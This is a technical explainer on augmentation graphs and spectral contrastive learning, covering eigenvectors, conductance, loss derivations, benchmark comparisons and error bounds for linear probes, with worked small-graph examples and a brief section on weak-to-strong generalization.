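# Augmentation graphs and spectral connectivity: how labels spread through pretrained representations

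## What is an augmentation graph, and what problem is it meant to explain?

An augmentation graph is a graph whose nodes are altered versions of training data, such as crops of a photograph. A link joins two nodes when a single original could have produced both. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) introduced the graph to explain why a model trained on unlabeled data, as in self-supervised learning, needs so few labels afterwards.

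Researchers have since applied it to a more puzzling observation. After a model trains without labels on a varied collection, a classifier fitted to labels from one part of the collection often gets the other parts right as well. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two breeds of dog, Brittanys and Bulldogs, and two of cat, Persians and Tabbies. The model trains on unlabelled pictures of all four. A classifier that then learns to tell dogs from cats using only labelled Brittanys and Persians can also tell Bulldogs from Tabbies. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the two parts differ in style, with labels for sketches of clocks and butterflies but not for photographs of them.

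The labels alone cannot explain this. A rule that calls every Brittany a dog and every Bulldog a cat agrees with all the labelled pictures, and so do many other rules. Something in the unlabelled stage must favour the correct rule, and the augmentation graph is a proposal for what it is.

### Pretraining, views and the linear probe

The unlabelled stage is called pretraining. A neural network trains on a large collection of inputs and learns to turn each one into features, a list of k numbers that later stages can use in place of the raw pixels.

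Contrastive learning is a family of pretraining methods that rely on data augmentation, which alters a picture at random by cropping it, blurring it or changing its colours. Each altered picture is called a view of the original. Shen and colleagues describe crops that keep only 8% of a picture, perhaps a tail or a patch of fur, and colour changes that can make a photograph look somewhat more like a sketch. Two views drawn independently from the same original make a positive pair, and views of two independently chosen originals make a negative pair. Training moves the features of positive pairs closer together and those of negative pairs further apart. It doesn't use class names, so a negative pair may show two different dogs.

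A pretrained network is usually tested with a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on its k features. For r classes, the probe has k × r weights. It scores each class by a weighted sum of the features and picks the class with the highest score. Such a classifier can draw only flat boundaries, so if it does well, pretraining must already have arranged the inputs so that flat boundaries separate most of them by class.

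In the relevant experiments, the probe is trained on labeled examples from one subpopulation, the source, and tested on another, the target, which has no labels. If the probe is also accurate on the target, the features have what HaoChen and colleagues called linear transferability in 2022. This requires more than separable clusters. Four breeds of dogs and cats could form four clusters that are easy to separate, but the line between Brittanys and Persians could still put Bulldogs on the cats' side. The clusters also have to be in the right positions relative to one another, which pretraining doesn't explicitly require.

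### Nodes, edges and a three-view example

The nodes of the augmentation graph are all possible views. Write a(x|o) for the probability that augmentation turns the original o into the view x. The weight of the edge between views x and x′ is

w(x,x′) = the average of a(x|o) · a(x′|o) over originals o,

with each original counted as often as it occurs in the population. This is the probability that a randomly drawn positive pair consists of x followed by x′. The weights over all ordered pairs therefore add up to 1. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog have a weight of practically zero, because no original yields both.

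A small example graph has two equally likely originals, A and B. A yields view 1 or view 2 with probability 1/2 each, and B yields view 2 or view 3 with probability 1/2 each. View 2 might be a close crop of brown fur that could come from either of two dog photographs. The weight between views 1 and 2 is the chance of drawing A (1/2) times the chance that A yields view 1 and then view 2 (1/2 × 1/2), which is 1/8. Either original can yield view 2 twice, so the weight of view 2 with itself is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. Neither original yields both view 1 and view 3, so the weight between them is 0.

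| Edge weight | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| View 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| View 3 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Views 1 and 3 never form a positive pair, but a path connects them through view 2. The whole theory depends on such paths. Two photographs of dogs may look nothing alike and still be connected by a chain of views in which each view shares an original image with the next.

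The 2022 paper calls the same object the positive-pair graph, since positive pairs can also come from sources other than augmentation.

### Measuring how well the graph hangs together

The last column of the table gives each view's degree, w(x), which is the sum of its edge weights and equals the probability that a random draw produces that view. Common views have large weights simply because they are common, and the normalised adjacency matrix corrects for this by dividing each weight w(x,x′) by √(w(x)·w(x′)). In the example, every diagonal entry becomes 1/2, the entries linking view 2 to its neighbours become about 0.354, and the entry for views 1 and 3 stays at 0.

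An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers, here one per view, that multiplication by the matrix only rescales. The scaling factor is called the eigenvalue, and the example has three eigenvalues.

| Eigenvalue | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.71 | 0.50 |

The eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 contains only the square roots of the degrees. The one with eigenvalue 1/2 is more useful because it places the views in the order of the chain, with view 2 between views 1 and 3. Each view's entries in these two eigenvectors are its k = 2 features: (0.50, 0.71) for view 1, (0.71, 0) for view 2 and (0.50, −0.71) for view 3. A linear probe trained to separate view 1 from view 3 can put its boundary exactly through view 2, which is connected equally to both.

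If B yields views 3 and 4 instead of 2 and 3, the graph splits into two pieces with no path between them, and its eigenvalues become 1, 1, 0 and 0. The eigenvalue 1 appears twice because there are two pieces. In *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, von Luxburg (2007) proves the general rule using the Laplacian, which is the identity matrix minus the normalised adjacency matrix. (She warns that authors use the name for several different matrices.) The Laplacian has the same eigenvectors as the normalised adjacency matrix, and each eigenvalue is 1 minus the old one, so the connected example has 0, 1/2 and 1. The number of zeros always equals the number of separate pieces because the Laplacian measures how much a list of numbers varies along the edges. To calculate this variation, we divide each entry by the square root of its view's degree, square the difference across each edge, multiply by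 the edge's weight and add up the results. The total is zero only if the scaled values are the same throughout each piece. Small but non-zero eigenvalues belong to lists that change slowly along the edges, which identify groups of views with few links between them. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) still measures connectivity this way, treating a smaller second eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix as a sign of a better-connected graph.

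A random walk makes the same facts easier to picture. Each step moves from the current view to a view chosen with probability proportional to the edge weight, which amounts to picking an original that could have produced the current view and drawing a fresh view of it. From view 1, the walk stays put half the time and moves to view 2 half the time. From view 2, it goes to view 1 or view 3 with probability 1/4 each. After one step from view 1, the chances of being at views 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. After two steps they are 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8, and after three they are 5/16, 1/2 and 3/16. The gap between the chances of being at views 1 and 3 halves at each step, and the eigenvalue 1/2 is the factor by which the effect of the starting view shrinks. If the graph is in two disconnected pieces, the effect of the starting piece never shrinks, because the walk can't cross to the other one.

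Conductance measures how easily the walk leaves a set of views. It is the edge weight leaving the set divided by the set's total degree, which is also the chance that a long-running walk currently inside the set will be outside it after one step. View 1 alone has conductance (1/8)/(1/4) = 1/2. Views 1 and 2 together have (1/8)/(3/4) = 1/6. HaoChen and colleagues remark in the 2021 paper that a single node always has conductance 1, but this leaves out the weight a view has with itself. The remark is nearly right when each original has a vast number of views. A related quantity, the expansion from a set A to a set B, counts only the weight that ends in B. It depends on direction, so the expansion from view 1 to view 2 is 1/2, while the expansion from view 2 to view 1 is 1/4.

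### The population graph and the empirical graph

In the example, the two originals make up the entire population. For real images, the theory must distinguish between the population graph and the empirical graph. The population graph contains every view of every image the data distribution could produce, including pictures that nobody has taken. The empirical graph contains only the views of the images in one finite dataset.

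Suppose the dataset holds ten thousand photographs. The views of any single photograph all link to one another, but two photographs are directly connected only if some view of one is identical, pixel for pixel, to some view of the other. That almost never happens, so the empirical graph is nearly empty apart from the links among views of the same photograph, as HaoChen and colleagues stress. It amounts to ten thousand separate clusters, and no label could spread from one to another.

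The population graph is also sparse, but it is far better connected. For example, images of two very different French bulldogs may be linked by a sequence of images of other French bulldogs, each closely resembling the next. The intermediate images need not appear in any training set, as long as the distribution could have produced them. The existence of such chains is an assumption about the data.

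In high dimensions, collecting more pictures would not make the empirical graph resemble the population graph, because the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension. The same problem arises with text. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat paraphrases as neighbours and point out that a finite sample may contain no neighbouring pairs even when the population has many.

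### Earlier graph methods, and what changed in 2021

Researchers were using empirical graphs to spread labels long before contrastive learning. To keep these graphs from having no edges, they connected examples that were merely close under a distance measure chosen in advance.

The use of eigenvectors comes from clustering. In 2001 Ng, Jordan and Weiss, in *On Spectral Clustering*, built a matrix of similarities that fall off with distance and normalised it as described above. They took its k leading eigenvectors as the columns of a new matrix, scaled each row to length 1, and ran an ordinary clustering algorithm on the rows. This separated two concentric rings of points, which the same algorithm failed to do on the raw coordinates. They also noted that when eigenvalues coincide, any rotation of their eigenvectors serves equally well, so the individual eigenvectors are unstable and only the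 space they span is dependable.

Belkin and Niyogi added labels in 2002, in *Using Manifold Structure for Partially Labelled Classification*. They linked each of 60,000 images of handwritten digits to its eight nearest neighbours and computed the smoothest eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian without using any labels. They then used the labelled images to fit a linear classifier on those eigenvectors. This was already, in outline, a linear probe on spectral features, and with 100 labels it did nearly as well as a nearest-neighbour classifier with 5,000.

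A year later Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, spread the labels directly. Labelled points keep their values, and every unlabelled point takes the weighted average of its neighbours. Its value is then the probability that a random walk starting there reaches a point labelled 1 before one labelled 0. On the three-view graph, with view 1 labelled 1 and view 3 labelled 0, view 2 gets 1/2. If only view 1 is labelled, all three views get that label, including view 3, which shares no original with view 1. The method depends on the quality of the graph, and they cautioned against "fully" trusting the graph structure. When they used pixel distances to tell handwritten 1s from 2s, the plain version called most of the images 1s, and accuracy recovered only after they corrected for the known proportions of the two classes.

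All three methods need a stored graph and a table of results with one row for each node. The 2021 paper needs neither. Augmentation defines the edges of its graph, so the choice of crops and colour changes replaces the distance measure. The graph is the population graph, which is far too large to write down, and a neural network computes each view's row from the view itself. HaoChen and colleagues devised a training loss for this, the spectral contrastive loss. It needs only sampled positive and negative pairs, so nobody has to construct the graph, and its minimum recovers the leading eigenvectors in a form that suits a linear probe. Because the network has limited capacity, what it learns from a finite sample can extend to views outside that sample, and the number of images required grows polynomially rather than exponentially.

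The graph also removed the assumption, common in earlier theories of contrastive learning, that the two views in a positive pair are independent once the class, or some other hidden variable, is known. This assumption is unrealistic, because two crops of one photograph of a dog have more in common than both showing a dog. The graph account allows the two views to be arbitrarily similar. It depends instead on a random walk's position within a class becoming nearly independent of its starting view well before the walk is likely to leave that class.

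### Supervisors that leave gaps

The line between source and target can also fall where a supervisor's competence ends, rather than between breeds or styles. A weak supervisor provides imperfect labels, and a more capable pretrained model, the student, trains on them. Lang and colleagues use a simple rule as the supervisor. It labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. They trained a linear probe on pretrained sentence features using only these labels. On reviews that the rule had left unlabelled, the worst of five training runs misjudged 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, where guessing would misjudge half. They call it coverage expansion when the student is accurate on inputs that the supervisor did not label, and pseudolabel correction when the student is more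 accurate than the labels it trained on. The supervisor can also be a neural network. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the standard set-up, in which a small pretrained model learns from true labels and then labels data for a large one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that when Burns and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and a student at the level of GPT-4, both language models from OpenAI, the student recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them.

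## How does contrastive training recover the graph's eigenvectors?

HaoChen and colleagues (2021) derived the spectral contrastive loss from the standard linear algebra problem of approximating a large matrix by a simpler one.

### From the matrix to the loss

Write Ā for the normalised adjacency matrix. With N views, it has N rows and N columns. Let F be a much narrower matrix that has one row of k numbers, u(x), for each view. The product FFᵀ is again N × N. Its entry for x and x′ is the inner product u(x)·u(x′), which multiplies the two rows number by number and adds up the results. The problem is to choose F so that FFᵀ comes as close as possible to Ā, which means minimising

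the sum over all x and x′ of [ w(x,x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)) − u(x)·u(x′) ]².

FFᵀ can have at most k non-zero eigenvalues, so by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem (1936), the closest fit keeps the k largest eigenvalues of Ā with their eigenvectors. This fit is possible because Ā, like FFᵀ, has no negative eigenvalues. The columns of the best F are the k leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The remaining error is the sum of the squares of the omitted eigenvalues. Rotating all the rows of F together gives an equally good fit, because a rotation leaves every inner product unchanged.

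The sum still has N² terms, so nobody could compute it for real images. The useful step is to replace each row u(x) by √w(x) · f(x), where f(x) is the list of features for view x. Expanding the square then gives three terms for each pair of views:

- w(x,x′)² / (w(x)w(x′)), which doesn't depend on f and can be dropped
- −2 · w(x,x′) · (f(x)·f(x′))
- w(x)w(x′) · (f(x)·f(x′))²

The square roots have cancelled, and the factors in front of the last two terms are probabilities. The chance of drawing x and x′ as a positive pair is w(x,x′), so summing the second term gives −2 times the average inner product over positive pairs. The chance of drawing x and x′ independently is w(x)w(x′), so the third term gives an average over negative pairs. Writing x⁺ for the other half of a positive pair, x⁻ for an independently drawn view and E for an average over random draws, the spectral contrastive loss is

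L(f) = −2 · E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²].

When the contrastive loss is at its minimum, the inner product f(x)·f(x′) approximates w(x,x′)/(w(x)w(x′)) as closely as k features allow, with errors on common views weighted more heavily. This ratio is how many times more likely the two views are to occur as a positive pair than as two independent draws.

In the three-view example, the two leading eigenvalues are 1 and 1/2. Multiplying the second eigenvector by √(1/2) and dividing each view's row by the square root of its degree gives the features (1, 1) for view 1, (1, 0) for view 2 and (1, −1) for view 3. Their inner products are as follows.

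| f(x)·f(x′) | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| View 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| View 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

These equal the ratios w(x,x′)/(w(x)w(x′)). For views 1 and 2, for instance, the ratio is (1/8)/(1/4 × 1/2) = 1. The match is exact because the only omitted eigenvalue is 0.

The loss for these features is −5/4. If the network gave every view the same features, (1, 0), the loss would be −1, so this kind of collapse doesn't minimize the loss. With k = 1, however, collapse is the best solution, because there is only room for the eigenvector built from the degrees, which doesn't distinguish view 1 from view 3.

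### Why scaling and mixing don't affect the probe

The features (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1) differ from those read off the eigenvectors earlier, such as (0.50, 0.71) for view 1. A lemma in the 2021 paper shows that a linear probe can make the same predictions from either set.

Let B be the matrix of the probe's weights, with one column per class. If we multiply every view's feature list by the same invertible k × k matrix Q, a probe with weights Q⁻¹B gives the same scores as before, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. This covers rotations and scaling by the square roots of the eigenvalues. Multiplying one view's features by a positive number, such as 1/√w(x), scales all of that view's class scores by the same factor, so the highest-scoring class doesn't change.

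The second half of the argument requires a probe without a constant term, since a constant added to each score would not scale with the rest. The features that minimise the loss can supply a constant instead. The leading eigenvector, divided by the square roots of the degrees, has the same value for every view, like the 1 in first place in the example, so the probe's weights on it can act as constants.

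The lemma guarantees only that equally good weights exist. If mixing makes a useful feature very small, its weight must be very large, and a probe trained on few labels with a penalty on large weights may not learn that weight. HaoChen and colleagues' theorem on finite sets of labels therefore allows the probe larger weights when the k-th eigenvalue is smaller.

### A network in place of the table

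The number of possible views grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the eigenvectors are too large to store as a table and a network has to represent them instead. The training algorithm takes a batch of images and draws two views of each. The first term of the loss uses the average inner product between views of the same image, and the second uses the average squared inner product between views of different images. The algorithm then adjusts the network to lower the total. On average, the batch loss equals the population loss, whatever the batch size.

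HaoChen and colleagues assume that the network can express at least one function that minimises the population loss. This assumption is strong, because such a function has to assign the right features to every view the data distribution could produce. They can relax it to require only a function whose loss is close to the minimum, but this adds some error. They also assume that training finds the minimum of the loss on the sample, and they ignore any effect of the optimisation method.

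The network must also not be too flexible, because a function free to take any value on each view could minimise the loss on the training images by fitting the nearly empty empirical graph. If R measures the network's capacity and its features stay bounded, the number of images needed to come within ε of the lowest population loss grows in proportion to k⁴R/ε². The number of classification errors that remain after that depends on the graph's conductance.

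### A version without negative pairs

In their 2022 paper HaoChen and colleagues rewrote the loss in a form that is easier to compare with other methods:

L_σ(f) = E[‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖²] + σ · ‖E[f(x)f(x)ᵀ] − I‖².

The first term is the average squared distance between the features of a positive pair. The second term compares the k × k matrix of average products of features, called the covariance in the paper, with the identity matrix I. This second term is smallest when each feature has an average square of 1 and different features are uncorrelated. The first term alone would be lowest if all views had the same features, and the second prevents that. The number σ sets the balance between the two terms.

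At σ = 1 this is the original loss plus the constant k. Expanding the squared distance gives 2E[‖f(x)‖²] − 2E[f(x)·f(x⁺)], and expanding the penalty gives E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²] − 2E[‖f(x)‖²] + k. The terms in ‖f(x)‖² cancel when the two are added. In the three-view example, the distance term is 1/2 and the penalty is 1/4. Their sum is 3/4, which equals the original loss of −5/4 plus k = 2.

The covariance in the example has 1 and 1/2 on its diagonal, which are the eigenvalues. The original loss therefore doesn't push the covariance all the way to the identity. It keeps features with eigenvalues near 1 at nearly full size and shrinks those that vary more between two views of the same original. Raising σ weakens the shrinkage, so at σ = 5 the average square of the second feature rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

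### The SimCLR loss and the 2021 benchmarks

SimCLR, which Chen and colleagues published in 2020, was already a standard method of contrastive learning. Its loss for a view x with partner x⁺ and views x₁, …, xₙ of other images can be written

−f(x)·f(x⁺) + log[ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) + exp(f(x)·f(x₁)) + … + exp(f(x)·f(xₙ)) ].

Unlike SimCLR's loss, the spectral loss leaves the positive pair out of the second term and averages squared inner products instead of taking the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Squaring penalizes an inner product of −1 as much as one of +1, so the features of unrelated views tend to become orthogonal. Under SimCLR, the loss keeps falling as these features turn to point in opposite directions.

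HaoChen and colleagues tested the spectral loss on four collections of labelled photographs. They pretrained for 800 passes through each of the three smaller collections and 100 passes through ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage of test images that a linear probe classified correctly. SimSiam, BYOL and MoCo v2 were other pretraining methods of the time.

| Pretraining method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
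|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral contrastive | 92.07 | 66.18 | 49.86 | 66.97 |
| SimCLR | 90.60 | 63.88 | 48.12 | 66.5 |
| SimSiam | 91.40 | 65.87 | 46.76 | 68.1 |
| BYOL | – | – | – | 66.5 |
| MoCo v2 | – | – | – | 67.4 |

On ImageNet, the spectral loss matched competing methods with batches of 384 images, whereas the original SimCLR experiments used 4,096. Its lead on the smaller datasets is less certain, partly because HaoChen and colleagues scaled all features to a fixed length, tried three lengths and reported the best result for each entry. On Tiny-ImageNet, the worst of the three lengths gave 40.82% accuracy, well below SimCLR. Results for SimCLR also vary between laboratories. In *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph* (2023), Tan, Zhang and colleagues reported 66.29% accuracy for SimCLR on CIFAR-100 after 400 epochs, slightly more than the spectral loss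 had reached after 800. They also remarked that the spectral loss is seldom used in practice.

The experiments depart from the theory in two ways. First, they fix the length of the features, which can exclude the true minimum. In the three-view example, the exact features have lengths √2, 1 and √2. Second, the probe used the output of an earlier part of the network instead of the features that entered the loss. HaoChen and colleagues had added extra layers between the two because they improved the results. The scores show that the loss trains a useful network, but they don't test whether the network recovered the eigenvectors.

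### Do other losses find the same eigenvectors?

Few people train with the spectral loss, so the theory's value depends partly on whether it also describes more popular losses. The detailed results are more uneven than the general claims suggest. *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026) describes it as a now-standard view that all the self-supervised losses recover the same leading eigenvectors and that their variety is "largely cosmetic". *Contextures* (2025) extends the idea to inputs paired with any kind of context, such as a view or a label.

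The agreement is closest for losses that pull positive pairs together while keeping the features spread out. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, minimize the squared distance between positive pairs over whitened features, which have mean zero and covariance I. They prove that the optimal features are the k leading eigenvectors after the constant one, divided by the square roots of the degrees. This solution is unique up to rotation if the last eigenvalue included is strictly larger than the next. For the three-view graph with k = 1, the single feature is (√2, 0, −√2), up to sign, which again puts view 2 in the middle.

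Whitening has a drawback when k is too large. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) shows that if the graph has fewer than k non-zero eigenvalues, the loss does not determine what the surplus features encode. Whitening still forces these features to have full size, so they may carry arbitrary information, whereas the spectral contrastive loss would shrink them to zero.

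Barlow Twins and VICReg, which are widely used and need no explicit negative pairs, only approximate whitening. Barlow Twins computes the correlations between the features of one view and those of its partner, and pushes this matrix towards the identity. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (Dai, Li and Schuurmans, 2026) shows that the features minimising this loss span the leading eigenvectors if they are also forced to be uncorrelated and of equal size. Without that constraint, any eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, suitably rescaled, also minimise the loss. In practice, Barlow Twins standardises each feature separately, which doesn't remove correlations between features, and VICReg replaces the strict constraint with penalties.

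Both methods also estimate their correlations or covariances from one batch at a time, which biases the loss roughly in inverse proportion to the batch size. The bias is therefore larger for small batches, even though part of the appeal of dropping negative pairs was that it would make large batches unnecessary. Dai and colleagues derive an unbiased version of one form of VICReg by using products between distinct images, as the spectral contrastive loss does for its negative pairs.

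SimCLR's loss, generally known as InfoNCE, is harder to fit into the theory. Tan and colleagues prove that minimising it is equivalent to minimising

tr(ZᵀLZ) + log R(Z),

where the rows of Z are the features and L is a Laplacian of the graph without the normalisation by degrees. The first part measures how much the features vary along the edges, as in spectral clustering. The second, log R(Z), keeps them from collapsing. Tan and colleagues call this spectral clustering, but their definition of the term allows any penalty in the second place. Requiring the columns of Z to be orthogonal and of length 1 would produce eigenvectors. Nothing in the theorem implies that log R(Z) does the same, so the result is weaker than the one for the spectral loss.

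InfoNCE has a different optimum, which Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) identify in *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning*. With unlimited data and an unrestricted score for each pair, the best score is proportional to the logarithm of w(x,x′)/(w(x)w(x′)), plus a term that depends on x alone. When the score must be an inner product of k features, a natural approximation keeps the k leading components of the matrix of logarithms, which need not be the graph's leading eigenvectors. The matrix of logarithms is similar to the graph's matrix when all the ratios are close to 1, because the logarithm of a number near 1 is roughly that number minus 1.

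In an augmentation graph, most of the ratios are 0. Views 1 and 3 of the example never form a positive pair, so the logarithm of their ratio is minus infinity, which no finite features can reproduce. Li and colleagues assume that the logarithms have a finite mean square, which excludes such graphs.

Dai and colleagues reach a related conclusion by treating the ratio as the exponential of an inner product. This exponential equals an ordinary inner product between infinitely long lists of features, each a non-linear function of the features SimCLR learns. SimCLR's features can therefore contain the information in the eigenvectors in a form that a linear probe can't use, and a non-linear classifier may do better. Linear probes scored about as well on benchmarks after SimCLR as after the spectral loss, which suggests that little is lost in practice for ordinary image classes.

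The two accounts also disagree about why SimCLR works better with large batches. Tan and colleagues point out that their theorem requires the batch to contain the whole dataset, so a larger batch comes closer to meeting that requirement. Dai and colleagues say the loss has the right minimum at any batch size if the network can express the ratios, and that more negative pairs only reduce the noise.

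Firm results are still possible with InfoNCE. *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning* (2026) gives each pair of examples a weight that falls off exponentially with their squared distance under a chosen measure of similarity. If the centred similarity matrix has rank no greater than the number of features, the best features are exactly its leading eigenvectors, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* instead bounds the classification error of standard InfoNCE without requiring the features to be eigenvectors. It starts from how closely positive pairs align and how evenly the features spread out, and derives a bound in terms of the graph's connectivity.

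The spectral account fits masked autoencoders least well. These models hide most of a picture's patches and train an encoder and a decoder to fill in the missing pixels. Each pair now consists of a partly hidden picture and the complete one, so the target is singular vectors, the counterpart of eigenvectors for a matrix whose rows and columns stand for different things. Dai and colleagues show that the squared error in the pixels determines only the average complete picture for each set of visible patches, and doesn't force the network to represent all the leading singular vectors. The decoder is also non-linear, and users discard it after pretraining, so a linear probe on the encoder may miss information that the decoder could extract. This is consistent with the results He and colleagues reported when they introduced the method in 2022. Linear probes did comparatively poorly, but retraining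 just the last block of the encoder raised accuracy considerably.

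## When does connectivity let a few labels classify the whole population?

Recovering the graph's leading eigenvectors is useful only if a linear probe can predict the classes from them. HaoChen and colleagues proved in 2021 that a linear probe can do this if views rarely cross from one class to another and the graph has few clusters.

### Two assumptions and a bound

The assumption about labels is that some classifier can predict an original's class from one view alone, with an error rate of at most some small ε. In the three-view graph, suppose original A is a dog and original B is a cat. View 2 comes up half the time, and any prediction from it is wrong half the time, so ε = 1/4. Photographs of dogs and cats almost never share a view, so HaoChen and colleagues expect ε to be exponentially small in typical cases.

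The assumption about clusters uses a number ρ_i for each i. Each way of cutting the graph into i non-empty parts has a highest conductance among its parts, and ρ_i is the lowest value this maximum can take. It never falls as i grows, because merging two parts gives a part whose conductance is at most the larger of their two conductances. The graph has at most m clusters if ρ_{m+1} is at least some reasonably large number ρ. Any cut into m + 1 parts then has to break up a cluster, so at least one part has conductance ρ or more.

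The theorem covers features that minimise the spectral contrastive loss over the whole population, with k at least twice the number of classes r. The probe classifies an original by a vote over its views. For the best linear probe,

error ≤ C · log k · ε / ρ²,

where C is a constant and ρ stands for ρ_i with i equal to k/2, rounded down. If k is more than 2m, the ρ from the cluster assumption can take its place. With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1, the ratio ε/ρ² is 0.01, so the error is about 1% before constants and logarithms. If no view is ambiguous, ε is 0 and the probe makes no errors at all.

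### The proof for two classes

A graph with four equally common views shows how the argument works. Views 1 and 2 show dogs, and views 3 and 4 show cats. At each step, the random walk moves between views 1 and 2, or between views 3 and 4, with probability 0.2. It moves between views 2 and 3 with probability 0.02, and otherwise stays put. That probability is 0.02 if 2% of originals can become either view 2 or view 3. The best classifier mislabels half of these originals' views, so ε is 0.01. Cutting between the classes gives ρ_2 = 0.01, but any cut into three parts must split a class, which raises ρ_3 to 0.2.

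Let g be the list of correct answers, with 1 for each dog view and 0 for each cat view. The Laplacian measures how much g varies along the edges. Only edges that join the two classes contribute, and with N equally common views the total is

gᵀLg = (N/2) × the probability that a positive pair contains views from both classes,

where L is the Laplacian. A positive pair can be split in this way only if the best classifier misreads at least one of its two views, which happens with probability 2ε at most. So gᵀLg is at most Nε. In the example, 1% of positive pairs are split and gᵀLg is 0.02, within the limit of 0.04.

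Next, divide g into two pieces. One is a combination of the k leading eigenvectors, which a linear probe can reproduce exactly. The other, h, is the remainder. Write λ_i for the i-th smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. The remainder contains only eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are λ_{k+1} or more, so it varies a lot for its size: hᵀLh is at least λ_{k+1} times the sum of the squares of h's entries. It also can't vary more than g as a whole. Therefore

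the sum of the squares of h's entries ≤ gᵀLg / λ_{k+1} ≤ Nε / λ_{k+1}.

The example's Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 0.019, 0.4 and 0.421. With k = 2, the sum of the remainder's squares is at most 0.02/0.4 = 0.05, and its actual value is about 0.0025. The probe's scores for the four views are 1.02, 0.97, 0.03 and −0.02, close to the correct 1, 1, 0 and 0.

To turn scores into decisions, the probe predicts "dog" whenever the score is above 1/2. It can then disagree with g only where the squared error is at least 1/4. The average squared error is at most ε/λ_{k+1}, so the probe disagrees with g on at most a fraction 4ε/λ_{k+1} of the views. The best classifier misclassifies a further fraction ε. Voting over an original's views at most doubles the error rate, since the vote is wrong only if at least half the views are misclassified. The full proof uses one list of answers for each class and adjusts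 the entries when some views are more common than others.

These steps already contain sizeable constants. If λ_{k+1} were exactly ρ², the example with ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1 would have a guaranteed error of at most about 8% instead of 1%. The bound is also pessimistic for the four-view graph, where it allows 5% of views to fall on the wrong side of 1/2, although none do.

### From eigenvalues to clusters

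The proof so far depends on λ_{k+1}, which is hard to picture. Higher-order Cheeger inequalities relate it to conductance. Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011), in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, considered i disjoint sets of nodes that need not cover the graph. They showed that the lowest achievable value of the highest conductance lies between λ_i/2 and a constant times i²√λ_i. For cuts that do cover the graph, as in the definition of ρ_i, *On Learning the Structure of Clusters in Graphs* (2022) gives the version

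λ_i / 2 ≤ ρ_i ≤ C · i³ · √λ_i.

The theorem needs the right-hand inequality, which implies that λ_i can't be small if every cut into i parts severs a large share of some part's edge weight. But squaring ρ_i turns the factor i³ into i⁶, which would make the bound far too weak for a graph with hundreds of clusters. Comparing ρ_i with a later eigenvalue reduces the factor to a logarithmic one, as *Spectral bounds of multi-way Cheeger constants via cyclomatic number* (2024) notes. HaoChen and colleagues use an inequality of this kind from Louis and Makarychev, in which ρ_i is at most a constant times √(λ_{2i} · log i). Taking i to be about k/2 shows that 1/λ_{k+1} is at most a constant times log k/ρ², which completes the proof.

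The loss from squaring ρ actually occurs in long thin clusters, so a general inequality can't avoid it. Take a chain of 100 equally common views in which the walk moves to each neighbour with probability 1/4. Cutting the chain in the middle gives two halves with conductance 0.005, while λ_2 is about 0.00025. Doubling the length of the chain halves the conductance but divides the eigenvalue by four. A cluster in which two typical views are many small steps apart is therefore much harder to label than you would expect from its conductance.

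The left-hand inequality shows why the number of features can't be smaller than the number of clusters. If a graph has m well-separated clusters, ρ_m is close to 0, so λ_m is too. With k < m features, λ_{k+1} is at most λ_m, so the bound ε/λ_{k+1} is too large to be useful.

For example, suppose that the dogs and cats from the start of the report form four equally large clusters, Brittanys, Bulldogs, Persians and Tabbies, with no links between them. The normalised adjacency matrix then has eigenvalue 1 with multiplicity four. With k = 2, any two-dimensional subspace of the corresponding four-dimensional eigenspace minimises the loss. One such subspace is spanned by a constant feature and a feature that separates Brittanys and Persians from Bulldogs and Tabbies. No linear probe on these two features can tell dogs from cats. With k = 4, the features can represent each breed separately, so a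 linear probe can assign any label to each breed.

For the same reason, several clusters can share a class. The theorem requires only that few links join dogs to cats and that k is large enough to represent the breeds separately, so Brittanys and Bulldogs need not be linked. The same features also work for a task with four classes, one for each breed. Earlier theory by Wei and colleagues (2020) for pseudolabelling, in which a model trains on its own predictions, essentially required the clusters and the classes to coincide.

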